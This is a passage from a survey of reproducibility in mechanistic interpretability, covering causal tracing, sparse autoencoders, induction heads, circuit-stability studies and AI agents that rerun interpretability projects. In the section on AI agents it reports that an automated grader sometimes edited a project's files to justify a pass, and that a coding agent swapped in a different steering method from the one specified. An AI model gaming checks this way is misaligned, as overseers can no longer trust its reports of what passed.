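### Real observations, wrong inferences

Causal tracing is the clearest case of a claim that shrank even though its experiments reproduce. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* applied tracing and ROME, the editing method built on it, to 652 facts in the language model GPT-J. Edits at layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, scored an average of 99% at installing a new answer, so a rerun of ROME would have succeeded.

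But average success was also above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so success at layer 6 was no evidence that the facts were stored there. The later team also found that facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* found something similar for sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's encoder reads features from a network's activations, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from those features. Researchers had trained autoencoders on different networks, found that their decoder directions matched closely, and concluded that the networks had learned the same features. The paper reproduced this match, finding that 98% of the features at the intermediate points it examined had a counterpart in a network trained from another seed.

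It then used an autoencoder trained on one network to reconstruct the activations of another, which did worse than always predicting the average activation. Rotating the second network's activations to line up with the first's restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The decoders did match, but that didn't show that one network's autoencoder would work on another. The rotation result still supports the weaker claim that the networks have similar features in different coordinates, at least for the two kinds of small transformer in the study.

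The permutation-group dispute is less clear-cut because only some of the original evidence reproduced. The evidence that did reproduce was as consistent with an explanation based on cosets as with one based on matrix multiplication, so further replication wouldn't have settled the question.

Replication mainly protects against observations that are flukes or mistakes. Most of the claims that shrank rested on sound observations. The error was in inferring from a high measurement how the network works or what explains most of its behaviour.

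### Cheap to attack

A claim that anyone can test in an afternoon has had more chances to fail than one that takes a laboratory a year to test. Training a model on modular addition takes very little compute. 575-lab reports that its longer run takes about 21 minutes on a single GPU, or about three hours on a CPU. It also published 400 snapshots of that run, so others can study how the circles form without training a model themselves.

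Most researchers can't afford to train a large language model, but they can download models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama and look for induction heads in them. The test for them needs only random tokens and scores each head on a natural scale from 0 to 1. Wang's team used it to check two of the 26 heads in their indirect-object circuit, and both were among the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-2 small.

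Other teams have applied the test well beyond the models it was designed for. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) used scores of this kind on three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested a model that handles both speech and text, using random speech tokens, random text tokens and a mixture of the two. Mostly the same heads scored highly on all three kinds of input, although the scores varied in strength.

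Whether a finding replicates can depend on the thresholds and requirements researchers choose. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured only where heads attend. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads (roughly 30) scored 0.3 or higher, and the best reached 0.98. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also required heads to raise the logit of the token they attend to. Only seven of the 1,024 heads in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, met both requirements. The claim that these models contain induction heads holds under either set of criteria, but a claim about how many they contain wouldn't.

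Ease of testing can't fully explain why some findings last, because it exposes weak claims just as readily. It makes a claim's survival more informative but doesn't make the claim more likely to survive. The indirect-object circuit, for example, is also in a small public model, and anyone can generate the test sentences from templates. Miller and colleagues call it the most studied circuit in any language model, and researchers found its limits through that study.

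Curve detectors show that public weights aren't enough to attract replications. InceptionV1 is freely available and curves are easy to draw, but few researchers have looked for curve detectors in other networks. One reason may be that there is no standard score for deciding whether a neuron counts as a curve detector. Another is probably that interest moved to language models.

### Do automatic methods find the same circuit twice?

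A few famous claims can't show how reproducible the field is as a whole. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the reproducibility of one part of it, the automatic search for circuits. These searches estimate how much each connection between a model's components affects the output, average the estimates over many prompts and keep the most important connections.

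The team examined GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the indirect-object task, choosing a verb form that agrees with its noun, and filling in a year later than one already given. For each case, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. This procedure, bootstrap resampling, shows how much a result depends on which prompts are sampled.

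They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical circuits score 1, and two circuits of ten connections that share five score 5/15, or 0.33. The average under bootstrap resampling was 0.561, so resampling the prompts alone could change a circuit considerably. New prompts from the same generator gave an average of 0.790, and rewording the prompts gave 0.799. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because the team didn't reword the prompts for the verb task.

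Changing the search settings could matter even more. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections and another produced a circuit of 10, with only three connections in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer either. The indirect-object circuits in the same model also differed greatly, but they are weaker evidence because none explained the model well. They contained only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

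Some of the variation comes from the models rather than the search. When the researchers calculated effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With a fast approximation that many searches use, the variation was much larger relative to the average effect, and often exceeded it.

The team suggests reporting a circuit as stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples, and describes this threshold as tentative. The index treats every connection as equally important, so a circuit whose core connections are stable but whose peripheral ones change would score poorly.

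Unstable lists of connections don't by themselves refute older claims. Wang's team, for example, found the 26-head circuit by hand and described it by the roles of its heads, and the same roles have been found in other models. But the instability is a good reason to distrust a claim that any one list is "the" circuit.

### What happened when AI agents repeated the work?

*The Story is Not the Science* introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reruns interpretability projects and grades them with a checklist. The test covered 30 projects. Human researchers wrote ten of them, and AI agents wrote the other 20. Of the AI-written projects, ten tried to replicate established results and ten investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

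The system checked whether each project's conclusions matched its results, whether the code ran and reproduced those results, and whether the finding held for at least one new model or input. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of the consistency of their reasoning and results.

These figures overstate the problems. The system evaluated every project three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed any of the three. The code checks failed 60% of the time on average, but one of them was whether a block of code needlessly repeated another, and human evaluators agreed with the system on that check in only 30% to 40% of projects. Some errors were ones the AI agents had corrected in the next block of code. Human-written projects passed 78.9% of the individual checks, only slightly more than the AI-written ones.

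Other failures were more serious. One agent replicating the indirect-object study concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Another gave a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. One human project lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper, and another included a notebook file that wouldn't open.

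Three of the paper's authors evaluated the projects separately, one to each project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that they had missed. Its agreement with the human evaluators fell from above 80% to about 45% when it couldn't run the code. But it also tended to be lenient, and in early tests it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

The study provides little evidence about the durable results. Induction heads and modular addition appear only as tasks for AI agents, and curve detectors don't appear at all. An agent may fail to replicate a finding through its own error, as clearly happened with the indirect-object circuit, or succeed by repeating a conclusion from its training data, a risk noted in the study. ROME is among the human projects, but working code wouldn't have revealed the flaw in the inference from its edits.

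Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, tried a more demanding kind of replication. They gave three AI systems a claim from each of 16 recent papers, but not the paper or its code, so each system had to design its own experiment. Three human experts and two language models graded the data, design, execution and analysis. The team's own system, also called Mechanist, received average human grades of 83.3% to 92.2% on these four criteria, and the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code received lower grades on all of them.

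The grades measure how well a system carried out its experiment. A system whose results contradicted the original paper could still get a high grade if it explained the difference plausibly, so the grades can't show how many of the 16 claims held up.

The comparison shows how easily a poor replication could make a sound claim look false. In one experiment, Claude Code replaced the specified method of steering the model's behaviour with a different one. It also used a fixed intervention strength, while Mechanist chose the strength using separate data. If the weaker experiment had found no effect, that would have been poor evidence against the original claim.

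All 16 papers were recent, so the results don't directly test claims from 2020 to 2023. The same design could test those claims, although the systems could probably give the published answers without testing them. Including some plausible but false claims would help, because a system that also confirmed those would be a poor test.

### Setting the threshold first

A replication is hard to judge if nobody has decided what would count as failure. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared the number of connections needed to explain the indirect-object task in a standard model and an adversarially trained one. The answer depended on how faithful the circuit had to be:

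| Required faithfulness | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing these numbers could report that either model had the smaller circuit. The paper avoids this by reporting several thresholds, and argues that anything less than 85% faithful does not count as a circuit.

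*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, published in May 2026, proposes four thresholds that researchers should fix before the analysis:

- The explanation's output probabilities should differ from the network's by less than 0.0001, using a standard measure called KL divergence.
- Its weights should match the network's with a mean squared error below 0.001, after allowing for rearrangements that don't change what the network computes.
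- The predicted and measured effects of patching individual components should have a correlation above 0.99.
- The predicted and measured losses after ablating components should also have a correlation above 0.99.

The paper applies these four tests to a small transformer that tracks nested brackets, and reports that three of them were almost impossible to fail. The explanation was built from the network's own weights, so the weights had to match. The formula used to predict patching and ablation effects was mathematically equal to the measured effects, apart from rounding. The explanation failed the remaining test, of output probabilities, with a difference 1.74 times the limit. The other three tests became meaningful when the author applied the explanation to networks trained from other seeds, where it failed, with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69.

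The author originally planned to predict the effects with a different method, which gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five networks. Replacing it was reasonable because it relies on gradients that become tiny and noisy once training has finished. But the replacement was guaranteed to pass within a single network. Researchers therefore need to set the measurement as well as the threshold in advance, and check that a wrong explanation could fail the test.

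Setting thresholds in advance can improve new tests of old claims, but it can't be used to judge the older papers, because their results are already known. For example, before searching other image networks for curve detectors, a team could publish how strongly a neuron must prefer one orientation, how many orientations a family of detectors must cover, and how many networks must contain such a family.
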